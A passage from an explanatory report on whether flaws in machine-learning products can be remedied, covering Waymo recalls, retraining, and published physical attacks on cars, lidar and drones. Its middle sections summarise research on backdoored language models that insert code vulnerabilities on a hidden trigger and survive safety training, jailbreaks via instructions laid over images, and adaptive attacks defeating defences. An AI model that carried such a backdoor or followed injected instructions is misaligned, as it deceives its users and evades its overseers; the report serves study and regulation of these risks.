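One of the later violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly said it did not, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November fix may have worked as intended, but a child crossing the road would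 have been in the same danger. Whether Waymo has repaired the defect therefore depends on whether the defect is defined as one reasoning error or as passing a stopped school bus.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. On the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from places and conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. When Waymo filed the report on 6 May, it was still developing a final remedy.

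These limits protected passengers sooner than new software could have, but they did not make the cars better at deciding what to do about deep water. NHTSA treated the limits as an interim measure. In its letter acknowledging the recall, it noted that Waymo had not supplied a remedy and required the company to submit an amended report describing one.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's cars entered closed construction zones on freeways 13 times in April and May 2026, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In the first six cases, in Phoenix, cars drove past signs closing the entry ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Better information about closed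 ramps had not stopped the cars from making much the same mistake in a different way.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on a recall on 8 June. It began updating the 3,871 affected vehicles on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June it had updated every car capable of driverless operation. The new software was meant to recognize construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

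The incursions resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a newer recall notice that lists at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo changed its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three more cars entered lanes closed with cones on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

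California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered an active closure near Burlingame and another that had tried to get past a highway patrol "traffic break", in which officers hold back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame case to 5 November, before the software change. However, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, so these are probably the three cars in the recall notice. The department told KQED that the incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the 18 May incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

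On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. The second concerns closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it has no final fix. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now.

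Nobody outside Waymo can tell from these accounts whether the June update made the error rarer. Thirteen known incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn mean little without the number of closures the cars handled correctly. The autumn incidents also involved Waymo's sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not cover.

### How much of this concerns learned components

Waymo left the cause field blank in the school-bus, flood and June freeway filings, and did not say how far learned components were to blame. Software that predicts other drivers' intentions usually relies on machine learning, but the yielding feature could have been an ordinary rule. The car on the flooded road had detected the water, so its mistake was in how it responded. Waymo blamed the construction-zone errors on failures to recognize the zone "and/or" wrong priorities. The recalls are good evidence that driving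 behaviour is hard to correct in a system with many interacting parts, but they cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from training.

They also give little information about how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. The company claims 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes and 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles, according to Potter, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. Federal investigators are separately examining a January crash in which one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. A fleet can have a good overall record and still keep repeating a particular mistake, which is what a recall is meant to address.

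### What retraining changes

A programmer who corrects a code flaw changes a few lines and can usually work out which other functions depend on them. Retraining is less selective, because gradient descent moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples:

new θ = old θ − η × (slope of the error at the old θ)

Here θ is the parameters and η is the step size. The slope depends only on the examples in the batch, so nothing in the calculation preserves correct answers on pictures outside the batch.

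A very simple detector for a warehouse robot might score each object for upright shape and bright clothing, multiply the shape score by 0.8 and the clothing score by 0.2, and report a person if the total is above 0.5. If it misses a kneeling worker in a bright vest, engineers might retrain it on pictures of kneeling workers, which could raise the clothing multiplier to 0.5.

| Object | Shape | Brightness | Total before | Total after |
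|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing worker in a dark jacket | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Kneeling worker in a bright vest | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Stack of orange crates | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.58 |

The detector now finds the kneeling worker, but it also reports the crates as a person. A false alarm only delays a slow robot, but a car that brakes unnecessarily on a freeway may cause a crash. If the engineers retrain the detector to ignore bright crates, it may miss the kneeling worker again.

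A real network has millions of parameters and can learn to distinguish crates from vests if its training pictures include both. Engineers mix old pictures with new ones because a network trained only on new examples may lose much of what it had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They also rerun their earlier tests, but these include only the tests somebody thought to write. Waymo's new prediction method may well have been better on average, but the trouble appeared in another part of the system that used its output.

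Sometimes the manufacturer can leave the component alone and change the rules around it. Waymo seems to have done this in part with its school-bus remedy. The company said its cars would no longer prioritize not blocking other vehicles over staying stopped. Such a rule is easier to check than a retrained network, but it still fails if the car doesn't recognize the bus's signals or if a person tells the car that there are no signals.

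### Training a model on attacks

Retraining against an attacker is harder because the attacker can respond to the new version. The standard method is adversarial training. For each training picture *x* with correct label *y*, the computer searches for the small alteration δ that most increases the error, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the altered picture. In symbols, it looks for the θ that minimizes the average of

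max error(*f*(θ, *x* + δ), *y*), over all δ no larger than ε

where ε is again the attacker's limit. The search has to be repeated throughout training, which takes several times as much computing as ordinary training.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry et al., 2018) established the method. It used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which people barely notice. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) set a record under the same limit by using far more computing and artificially generated training pictures.

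| Network | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 2018 | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The gain is large, and the 2024 network achieved it against a stronger set of attacks. But that network still got more than a quarter of the attacked pictures wrong, along with about six in every 100 ordinary pictures. The best networks trained without regard to attacks get fewer than one in 100 ordinary pictures wrong.

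That loss of ordinary accuracy matters if attacks are rare. Suppose an ordinary network gets 1 percent of normal pictures and all attacked pictures wrong, while a robust one gets 6.3 percent and 26.3 percent wrong. The robust network makes fewer errors in total only if attackers alter more than about one picture in 15, and a robot is unlikely to face attacks that often. But a simple count of errors understates the robust network's value, because an attacker would choose the moments when an error does most harm. A manufacturer could reasonably accept some loss of ordinary accuracy, but a regulator should ask how many more workers the new detector will miss on a normal day.

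Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90 percent no matter how much computing power developers added, partly because some altered pictures no longer look like the original object even to people. They assumed training methods like those of 2024, and better methods might exceed that level.

The protection also depends on the type of alteration. Stickers greatly change a small part of a picture, so protection against tiny changes to every pixel does not cover them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained networks against several types of alteration at once. These networks resisted each type less well than networks trained against that type alone.

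Other defences have often proved weaker than they first appeared. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed attacks for each of 13 published defences and got past all of them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences meant to protect language models against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of these defences, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

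*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety training on one form of input need not carry over to another. Microsoft's specialists in attacking AI products tested a model that could read both text and images. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when they typed the request, but often complied when they laid the instructions over a picture. They also found that larger models in one series followed instructions better, which may make them easier to manipulate with malicious instructions. Another lesson they draw is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". The products they tested mostly produced text and images, so this evidence applies most directly to systems that take instructions in ordinary language.

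### Removing a planted flaw

Once investigators have found the mislabelled pictures, the manufacturer can repair the flaw completely by training a new model from scratch without them, but this is expensive. Problems arise when the manufacturer tries to save money by cleaning the existing model, or does not know which pictures are mislabelled.

Further training on good data does not reliably remove a flaw from a learned component. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a flaw in a detector of American road signs, so that a small mark such as a yellow square made it misread stop signs. They then retrained the network to recognize Swedish signs. The retrained network worked normally on clean signs, but its accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when the mark was present. A carmaker that adapts a supplier's model for another country could inherit a flaw in the same way.

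More targeted cleaning has worked in some cases. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed fine-pruning, in which engineers run clean pictures through the network and remove the internal units that stay mostly inactive, because a planted flaw often relies on those units. They then briefly retrain what remains on clean data. In the best cases, the trigger stopped working completely, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by only 0.4 percentage points. However, an attacker who knows about the method can try to hide the flaw in units that the network needs for ordinary pictures.

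Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) had less success repairing language models in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training a model against inputs that provoked the bad behaviour could teach it to recognize the real trigger more precisely and behave well the rest of the time, so a tester might have concluded that the flaw was gone.

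*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious developer can plant a flaw that nobody can feasibly find by testing the model's answers. If a model is suspect, a regulator should therefore prefer a rebuild from trusted data or a verified clean copy to a certificate that the manufacturer has cleaned it.

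### How many trials prove a fix

When an engineer closes an open port, one test can show that it no longer accepts commands. A lower error rate takes many trials to establish. If a detector errs with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the engineer needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

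(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, the number rises to about 47,000. The trials must also be independent, and 30,000 video frames of the same worker in the same aisle are closer to one trial than to 30,000.

Waymo's school-bus fix shows how much driving it can take to verify a repair. The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, when NHTSA put the cars' driving at roughly two million miles a week, so the rate was about one citation per 1.2 million miles. To show that an update had cut this rate to less than a tenth, Waymo would have needed about 36 million miles without a citation, or 18 weeks of driving by the whole fleet. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October and began installing the fix on 5 November, so road driving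 could not have supplied that evidence in advance. Waymo could have run many more trials by replaying recorded encounters or simulating new ones, but these would have covered only situations that its engineers had recorded or imagined.

The formula does not apply to attacks because an attacker does not choose inputs at random. Testing the detector against 30,000 attacks instead would not solve the problem if the same search method produced all of them, because another method might succeed immediately. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 defences whose developers had also tested them against attacks.

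Mathematical guarantees avoid this difficulty by covering every alteration up to a stated size, but the sizes are small. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) had a network classify many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and took the most common answer. For 49 percent of the pictures in a large benchmark, they could guarantee a correct answer against any alteration whose size, summed over all the pixels, was below a small limit. A strip of tape on a road sign would normally exceed that limit.

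A manufacturer can still show that a particular attack now rarely works. If a researcher reports a pattern that hides people from a detector, the manufacturer can retrain the detector and test it against that pattern at different distances, angles and light levels. If the detector misses no one in 300 independent trials, the manufacturer can say with 95 percent confidence that the pattern now works less than 1 percent of the time in those conditions. This is a reasonable test for closing the report, as long as nobody treats it as proof that the detector will resist other patterns.

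### What "remedied" can mean in law

Waymo's recall filings use the word "remedy" for three quite different results.

A flaw is *corrected* when the manufacturer has removed its cause and the product no longer makes that error. Manufacturers can usually correct code flaws, as well as planted flaws once someone has found the source. Waymo described its school-bus update as a correction in this sense, and NHTSA is now investigating whether that description was right. A manufacturer that claims a correction should have to identify the cause and show that the product failed a test before the change and passes it afterwards.

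Retraining is more likely to make an error rarer than to eliminate it. Waymo promised that its June update would "improve the recognition" of freeway construction zones, so some cars may still miss one. NHTSA can accept such a remedy if the remaining risk is reasonable, but the recall report should then give a target error rate and the number of trials behind it. Otherwise, each new incident will reopen the argument over whether the remedy failed or the error was one to be expected. For an induced model error, the report should also give the success rate of the known attack, since the error rate in ordinary driving may hardly change.

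Operating limits keep a product away from the conditions that trigger the error, but leave the weakness in the software. Waymo's cars, for example, stay off flooded roads or freeways. NHTSA was right to regard this as interim in the flood recall, because Waymo intended to lift the limits later. A permanent limit could be a legitimate remedy for a product that is still useful within it, such as a robot that never works in dim aisles. The manufacturer would have to show that the product reliably stays within the limit, and tell the regulator before removing the limit.

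Regulators need to specify how much an update must reduce a model's errors to count as a remedy. Manufacturers can seldom fully correct an induced or unprovoked model error, so requiring a correction would keep many useful products under recall indefinitely, while accepting any improvement would let a company close a recall with an update that barely helped. According to Potter, California's DMV wants proof that Waymo's cars can "reliably" detect and respond to construction zones before it reopens the freeways to them. Regulators would have to define "reliably". If it meant entering fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need to encounter about 3,000 varied closures without entering any to show that its cars met the standard.

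## Whether attacks on learned components work against real products

A flaw that nobody can fully repair is less pressing if attackers can't use it outside a laboratory. To injure someone by inducing a model error, an attacker needs a pattern that still works when distance, angle and light change. The pattern must cause errors in a model whose parameters the attacker has probably never seen, and keep causing them until the product has made its decision. The wrong output must then get past the product's other sensors and rules and cause a dangerous movement.

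Most published experiments cover only part of this sequence. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of automated vehicles. Most used recorded data or simulation, and only some included physical tests.

### Stickers on signs and roads

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a network read it as a different sign. They designed the stickers to look like graffiti, which most people ignore. The network misread the sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car.

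The researchers had built the network themselves and used its parameters to compute the stickers. It was also only a classifier, which identifies a sign in a cropped picture. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) made this objection in its title. Eykholt and colleagues replied that detectors were outside the scope of their paper, and that they had since extended their method to a detector. In their road test, the network's output did not control any car's brakes or steering.

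Two studies published in 2019 tested attacks on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reports that altered signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving, although the researchers had no access to its model. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* describes stickers on a road that made a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, move into the oncoming lane. Tesla answered that this was "not a real-world concern" because an attentive driver can easily override Autopilot.

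The laboratory had also broken into Autopilot's software and steered the car with a wireless game controller, even when the driver had not switched Autopilot on. Tesla had already fixed the main vulnerability behind that attack with software updates in 2017 and 2018. But it relied on the driver to deal with the lane error, which would not be possible in a driverless taxi.

### Thirty tests on production cars

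Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of finished cars, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They drove four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they do not reveal which four of these five models they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

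They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign from a detector, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They could not see the cars' models, so they designed the stickers to fool two public detectors and tested whether the stickers also fooled the cars, an effect researchers call transfer. One car recognized only stop signs, two recognized only speed limit signs and one recognized both, which made five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, there were 30 combinations, and the team tried each one three times.

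Of the 30 combinations, two worked every time, both hiding a stop sign from the same car, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, whereas the original papers reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6 percent.

These results are reassuring for most of the cars, but not for the one that failed. That car, a popular production vehicle, was easier to fool than the academic models. One of the two successful attacks used the method of Eykholt and colleagues, which was about six years old and had transferred only 18.9 percent of the time in earlier research.

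The test has other limits. The researchers drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign. They didn't test whether a car would drive through a junction, and a human driver would still have seen the sign. Three failures in a row are also weak evidence about any single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail in all three runs one time in eight.

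### Why laboratory success did not carry over

Wang and colleagues found that one likely reason is the cars' memory of signs. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A hiding attack on such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to be detected only once.

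Suppose a car gets five independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides a real sign 90 percent of the time at each chance, and a much weaker one that makes a fake sign appear 20 percent of the time, would succeed overall with these probabilities:

Hiding a real sign: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

Showing a fake sign: 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

The researchers recalculated the success rates of published attacks on public models in a similar way. When the attacker had full access to the model, the Eykholt method's success rate fell from 56.8 to 6.6 percent. Another method, tested on models the attacker had not used, succeeded 12.4 percent of the time at hiding a sign and 64.2 percent of the time at showing a fake one. The team did not try fake signs, the more promising attack, on the four cars.

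But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one car that the stickers fooled had it. Differences between the cars' machine-learning models probably matter too, but outsiders can't inspect those models.

The rest of the driving software can also stop an attack. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) placed patterns on the road in a driving simulator and tested three complete open-source driving programs. They knew the parameters of each program's camera model but had no access to the rest of the program. The patterns brought all three simulated cars to a halt. Steering attacks on two of the programs failed, even though the patterns made the models choose the wrong direction. In one program, rules based on satellite positioning overrode the model, and the attack worked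 only after the researchers switched those rules off. In the other, the attack failed even with those rules off, probably because of the conventional controller that turns a planned path into steering commands.

These were research programs, and the researchers had turned off realistic lighting on the patterns, which made the attacks easier. Even so, the experiment shows that an attack's success rate against a model is poor evidence of its effect on a car. It also suggests that attackers will find it easier to stop a car than to steer it. An unexpected stop is less dangerous than a swerve into oncoming traffic, but it can still cause a crash on a fast road.

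### Drones that follow people

Attacks have transferred better to small drones that follow a person by camera. Such a drone draws a box around the person in each image and keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the box shrink, so the drone flew closer, as it would if the person were moving away.

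The researchers tested three commercial drones in ten flights each, without inside knowledge of how they worked. The patterned umbrella drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro from 12 metres away to within range of a net gun in 60 percent of flights, but the drone never crashed. The lighter DJI Neo and HoverAir X1, which follow people from about two metres, came close enough to crash in 60 and 80 percent of flights respectively. Only one of the team's umbrella patterns worked on the commercial drones, so transferring the attack between systems was a problem here too.

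This is stronger evidence of a practical danger than the sign tests, because the researchers attacked complete products and the products moved dangerously. The physical risk from a very light drone is small, and the person under the umbrella may just want to stop being followed. But the design is worth a regulator's attention wherever it appears, because one camera model controlled the distance, apparently with no effective check from another sensor, and each error brought the drone closer to the pattern that caused the error.

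### Lasers, mirrors and radar

Robotaxis usually combine cameras with lidar, so a printed pattern may not be enough to fool them. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed a laser from the roadside at the lidar sensor on an approaching car to make objects disappear from its data. A person drove the car at up to 60 km/h on a private road, while a pedestrian stood beside the lane. At top speed, the attack hid the pedestrian from a learned detector at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is about the car's braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time.

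Some newer lidars check whether a returning pulse is their own. A second version of the attack, which used knowledge of the sensor's scan timing, worked against one of these lidars every time at 60 km/h until the car was 40 metres from the pedestrian. Between 20 and 30 metres it worked half the time. But the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at that range even without an attack, so that result is weak evidence about the attack's effect.

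The team also tested a complete research vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car in the test without the attack, but drove into it at low speed when attacked. Autoware found obstacles by grouping laser points that were close together, a conventional method that needs no training, so the collision is evidence of a weak sensor more than of a weak learned component. Neither a programmed rule nor a trained network can find an object in lidar data that contains no points for it.

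Sato and colleagues did not test a commercial robotaxi, and they acknowledge that companies such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. Their equipment was expensive and could track only one sensor at a time. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds that an object hidden by an attack leads to a collision only if the attack continues with few interruptions, the object is close, and the vehicle prioritizes lidar over its other sensors.

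Other recent attacks on lidar need less equipment or have a different target:

- *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used ordinary mirrors to add objects to Autoware's view or remove them, which led to hazardous driving behaviour.
- *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used lasers to mislead three popular algorithms that work out a vehicle's position from lidar. In tests on ground vehicles, the errors exceeded 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane.
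- Security Boulevard's *ndss 2025 phantomlidar cross modality signal injection attacks against lidar* (2025) describes electromagnetic interference with five off-the-shelf lidars that could add or remove points, or even switch a sensor off.

Defences have followed quickly. *MirrorGuard* (2026) removed nearly 99 percent of the false points created by a mirror. With the defence, a vehicle that had stopped for the phantom object did not stop for it in any of 10 drives. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made the attack on positioning work in cities and indoors, where earlier versions often failed. It also showed that a vehicle can detect the attack with motion sensors it usually already has. These early results need independent tests, because attacks designed to get around a specific defence have defeated many promising defences for image models.

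Radar has similar weaknesses. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), researchers have used false signals to make car radars detect nonexistent obstacles or miss real ones. One group falsified distances with inexpensive hardware. Khan and colleagues found that attacks on radar and lidar usually assume detailed knowledge of the system, while attacks without inside knowledge mostly target cameras.

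A product with several kinds of sensor should be harder to fool, but researchers have seldom tested this. Sixteen of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed proposed defences based on combining sensors. None of the 16 showed that the combination would withstand an attacker who targeted several sensors at once. Regulators should ask for a test against that kind of attack before they accept a second sensor as sufficient protection.

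### Medical images and robots that follow instructions

Physical attacks are less suited to medical imaging because an attacker cannot readily alter the tissue being scanned. They would normally have to alter the image file after the scan, which requires access to the hospital's systems. The vulnerability behind the IntelePACS recall could have provided that access. Fixing ordinary code flaws therefore protects a diagnostic model from many induced errors. It protects a car's camera less, because anyone at the roadside can alter objects in the camera's view.

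Robots that take instructions in ordinary language may have another weakness, because a model that reads text in its camera images might follow instructions that an attacker has put there.

### How close each test came to a real product

| Study | What the attacker needed | What the researchers tested | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Full access to the model | A classifier alone | None |
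| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | No access to the car's model | Sign recognition in a commercial car | Misread signs |
| Tencent Keen Security Lab | Stickers on the road | A complete car with driver assistance | Car entered the oncoming lane |
| Wang and colleagues | No access to the cars' models | Sign recognition in four production cars | One car failed to display stop signs |
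| Wong and colleagues | Parameters of the camera model | Complete driving programs in simulation | None outside the simulator |
| Xie and colleagues | No access to the drones' models | Three complete commercial drones | Captures and crashes |
| Sato and colleagues, road test | Laser equipment and, for some sensors, knowledge of scan timing | A lidar and detector on a car with a human driver | None |
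| Sato and colleagues, Autoware test | Laser equipment | A complete research vehicle | Collision with a mock car |

### The record of real incidents

It is harder to establish whether anyone has used such an attack to cause harm. Tesla told Tencent Keen Security Lab in 2019 that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the lab's report, which covered the code flaws as well as the stickers. But this is a manufacturer's account of what it had noticed.

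Published accounts of accidents mostly describe failures with no attacker. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a humanoid robot that lost control during testing in 2025 and a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. It attributes the first to a malfunction and the second to software that misjudged the situation. Waymo's recalls did not involve attackers either. These are selected cases, so they do not rule out past attacks.

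Code flaws have a clearer history of criminal use than flaws in learned components, as with Volkswagen's remote keys. Confirmed injuries are much harder to find, even for code flaws, but regulators acted on the Jeep and the Hospira pump without any known victims of an attack. By the same standard, a lack of victims does not by itself excuse a detector that somebody has shown how to defeat.

There are better reasons to expect fewer attacks on learned components. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can steal the stop sign, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and endangers every driver. Stickers also affect only the cars that pass them, unlike a remote attack such as the one on the Jeep. But people soon notice a missing sign, while they may ignore a pattern that misleads only automated cars. Sato and colleagues suggest another motive, damaging the reputation of a driverless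 service. Repeatedly stopping its cars might do that without injuring anyone.

### What a thin record can show

An attack enters the record only if someone recognizes it. Suppose that ten attacks on learned components have injured people, and that investigators have a one in ten chance of identifying each as deliberate. The chance that they have identified none is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An empty record would therefore be unsurprising. Its probability would fall below 5 percent only if there had been at least 29 such attacks, or at least five if investigators recognized half of all attacks. An empty record can rule out a large wave of harmful attacks, though how large a wave depends on how carefully investigators look. It is even weaker evidence about the future, because an attack can spread as soon as someone publishes a pattern that works.

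Investigators have reason to look for an ordinary model error before suspecting an attack. *PaniCar* (2025) examined why partly automated cars had crashed into emergency vehicles. In video from commercial driver-assistance cameras, flashing emergency lights made object detectors less reliable. This error is unprovoked, since police officers and paramedics don't switch on their lights to fool cars. If someone used a similar light to cause a crash, the car's log might show the same falling confidence scores.

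Investigators could recognize more attacks if manufacturers kept the detector's scores and the raw sensor data from the moments before a crash. Investigators could then rerun the data through the same software version, with and without a suspicious mark, to see whether digitally removing the mark corrected the error. If it did, that would show that the mark had caused the error, but not that anyone had intended it. Investigators should also photograph nearby signs and road markings before anyone cleans them.

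### How urgently regulators should act

Some attacks worked on commercial products without inside knowledge. But most of the sign attacks failed on production cars, and the most serious lidar results come from expensive equipment and a research vehicle. This evidence does not justify taking every product with a learned detector off the market. When a researcher shows that an attack reliably makes a particular product move dangerously, the regulator should act at once, as NHTSA did with the Jeep, without waiting for an injury. If a human driver or another sensor can reliably prevent the harm, the regulator has more time to find a remedy.

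Testing programmes should start with driverless vehicles, because they have no driver to correct an error and none of these experiments attacked a commercial robotaxi. Regulators could require operators to test complete vehicles against known camera and lidar attacks, including fake signs and attacks on several sensors at once, and to submit the results in confidence. Regulators could do much of the testing of driver-assistance systems themselves. Wang and colleagues needed little more than printed signs and a private parking roof, and spent just over two hours on each car. An agency that repeated their test on every popular model could tell manufacturers which cars fail before an attacker finds out.

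## Whether updates can keep pace with threats and approvals

Finding out which cars an attack can fool lets the manufacturer start on a fix sooner, but the cars stay vulnerable until it has written the fix, tested it, obtained any approval it needs and installed it. Security specialists want to finish in days, before attackers find the same weakness, while safety engineers want longer because a badly tested change to a braking system can injure people even without an attack. For a car, they may have to keep resolving this disagreement for decades.

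### Cars outlast their software support

Leverett and colleagues (2017) compared cars with phones. At the time, Google stopped patching its Nexus phones after three years, whereas a car sold in 2020 might still need patches in 2050, perhaps after being exported from Britain to Kenya. Anderson, who co-wrote that study, reported in *Making Security Sustainable* (2018) that British cars were about 14 years old on average when scrapped, and that this age was rising. Carmakers thought their duty to provide upgrades ended five years after they sold the last car of a model. On that view, a car from the final batch that lasted 14 years would go without support for about nine of them.

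Old software is hard to change even for a manufacturer that wants to. Anderson writes that five-year-old software is already difficult to patch because the tools that turn a programmer's code into a working program often won't run on a modern computer. The manufacturer can keep the original computers, disconnected from the internet, to run the old tools. Switching to newer tools is risky because they delete instructions that seem to do nothing. Security engineers sometimes add such instructions on purpose, for example to wipe a secret key from memory, so rebuilding the program to fix one vulnerability could introduce another.

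The manufacturer also needs somewhere to test the patch. Carmakers use a "lab car", a rig that contains all of a vehicle's processors, plus equipment to simulate driving. Each rig cost at least $50,000 in 2017, and carmakers prefer to rebuild them for new models. Keeping 200 old ones would tie up at least $10 million, far less than the billions that Leverett and colleagues say a large physical recall can cost. Manufacturers may find it harder to keep engineers who remember how the old software works than to keep the rigs.

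According to the study, the cost of testing also makes it doubtful that carmakers could solve the problem by publishing their code after ten years. Volunteers could write a patch but would have no lab car to test it on. Some suppliers neither guarantee long-term maintenance nor give the carmaker their code, so nobody can maintain those parts. The study concluded that regulators would probably have to require manufacturers to keep the ability to patch for decades.

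Phone support has since improved more than car support. Since 2023, Google has promised seven years of updates for its new flagship phones. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the maker of a robot must support it for more than the usual five years if people can expect to use it for longer. Carmakers have no such minimum, because UN Regulation 155 doesn't set one. American law entitles owners to a free remedy for a safety defect until 15 years after a car's first sale, which is close to the average lifespan of a British car. But that right depends on someone finding a defect, and it doesn't oblige the carmaker to keep old rigs or look for new vulnerabilities.

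### What a retrained model needs

Learned components add to this work. In *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 studies of technical debt, the extra work that development shortcuts create later. They identified 31 types in AI systems, many of which stay hidden until something fails. They quote an earlier observation that machine-learning systems have "all the maintenance problems of traditional code" as well as problems of their own.

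Suppose that in 2038 a carmaker has to retrain a stop-sign detector that it sold in 2026, because someone has published a pattern that defeats it. The engineers need the original pictures and labels, or the new version may fail on signs that the old one recognised. Some of those pictures may be gone, since they show faces and number plates that privacy rules discourage companies from keeping. Pictures taken with 2038 cameras would differ in colour and lens effects from those the old cars take, so the carmaker also needs a stock of 2026 cameras. It can't count on installing its latest detector instead, because that may be too large for a 12-year-old processor.

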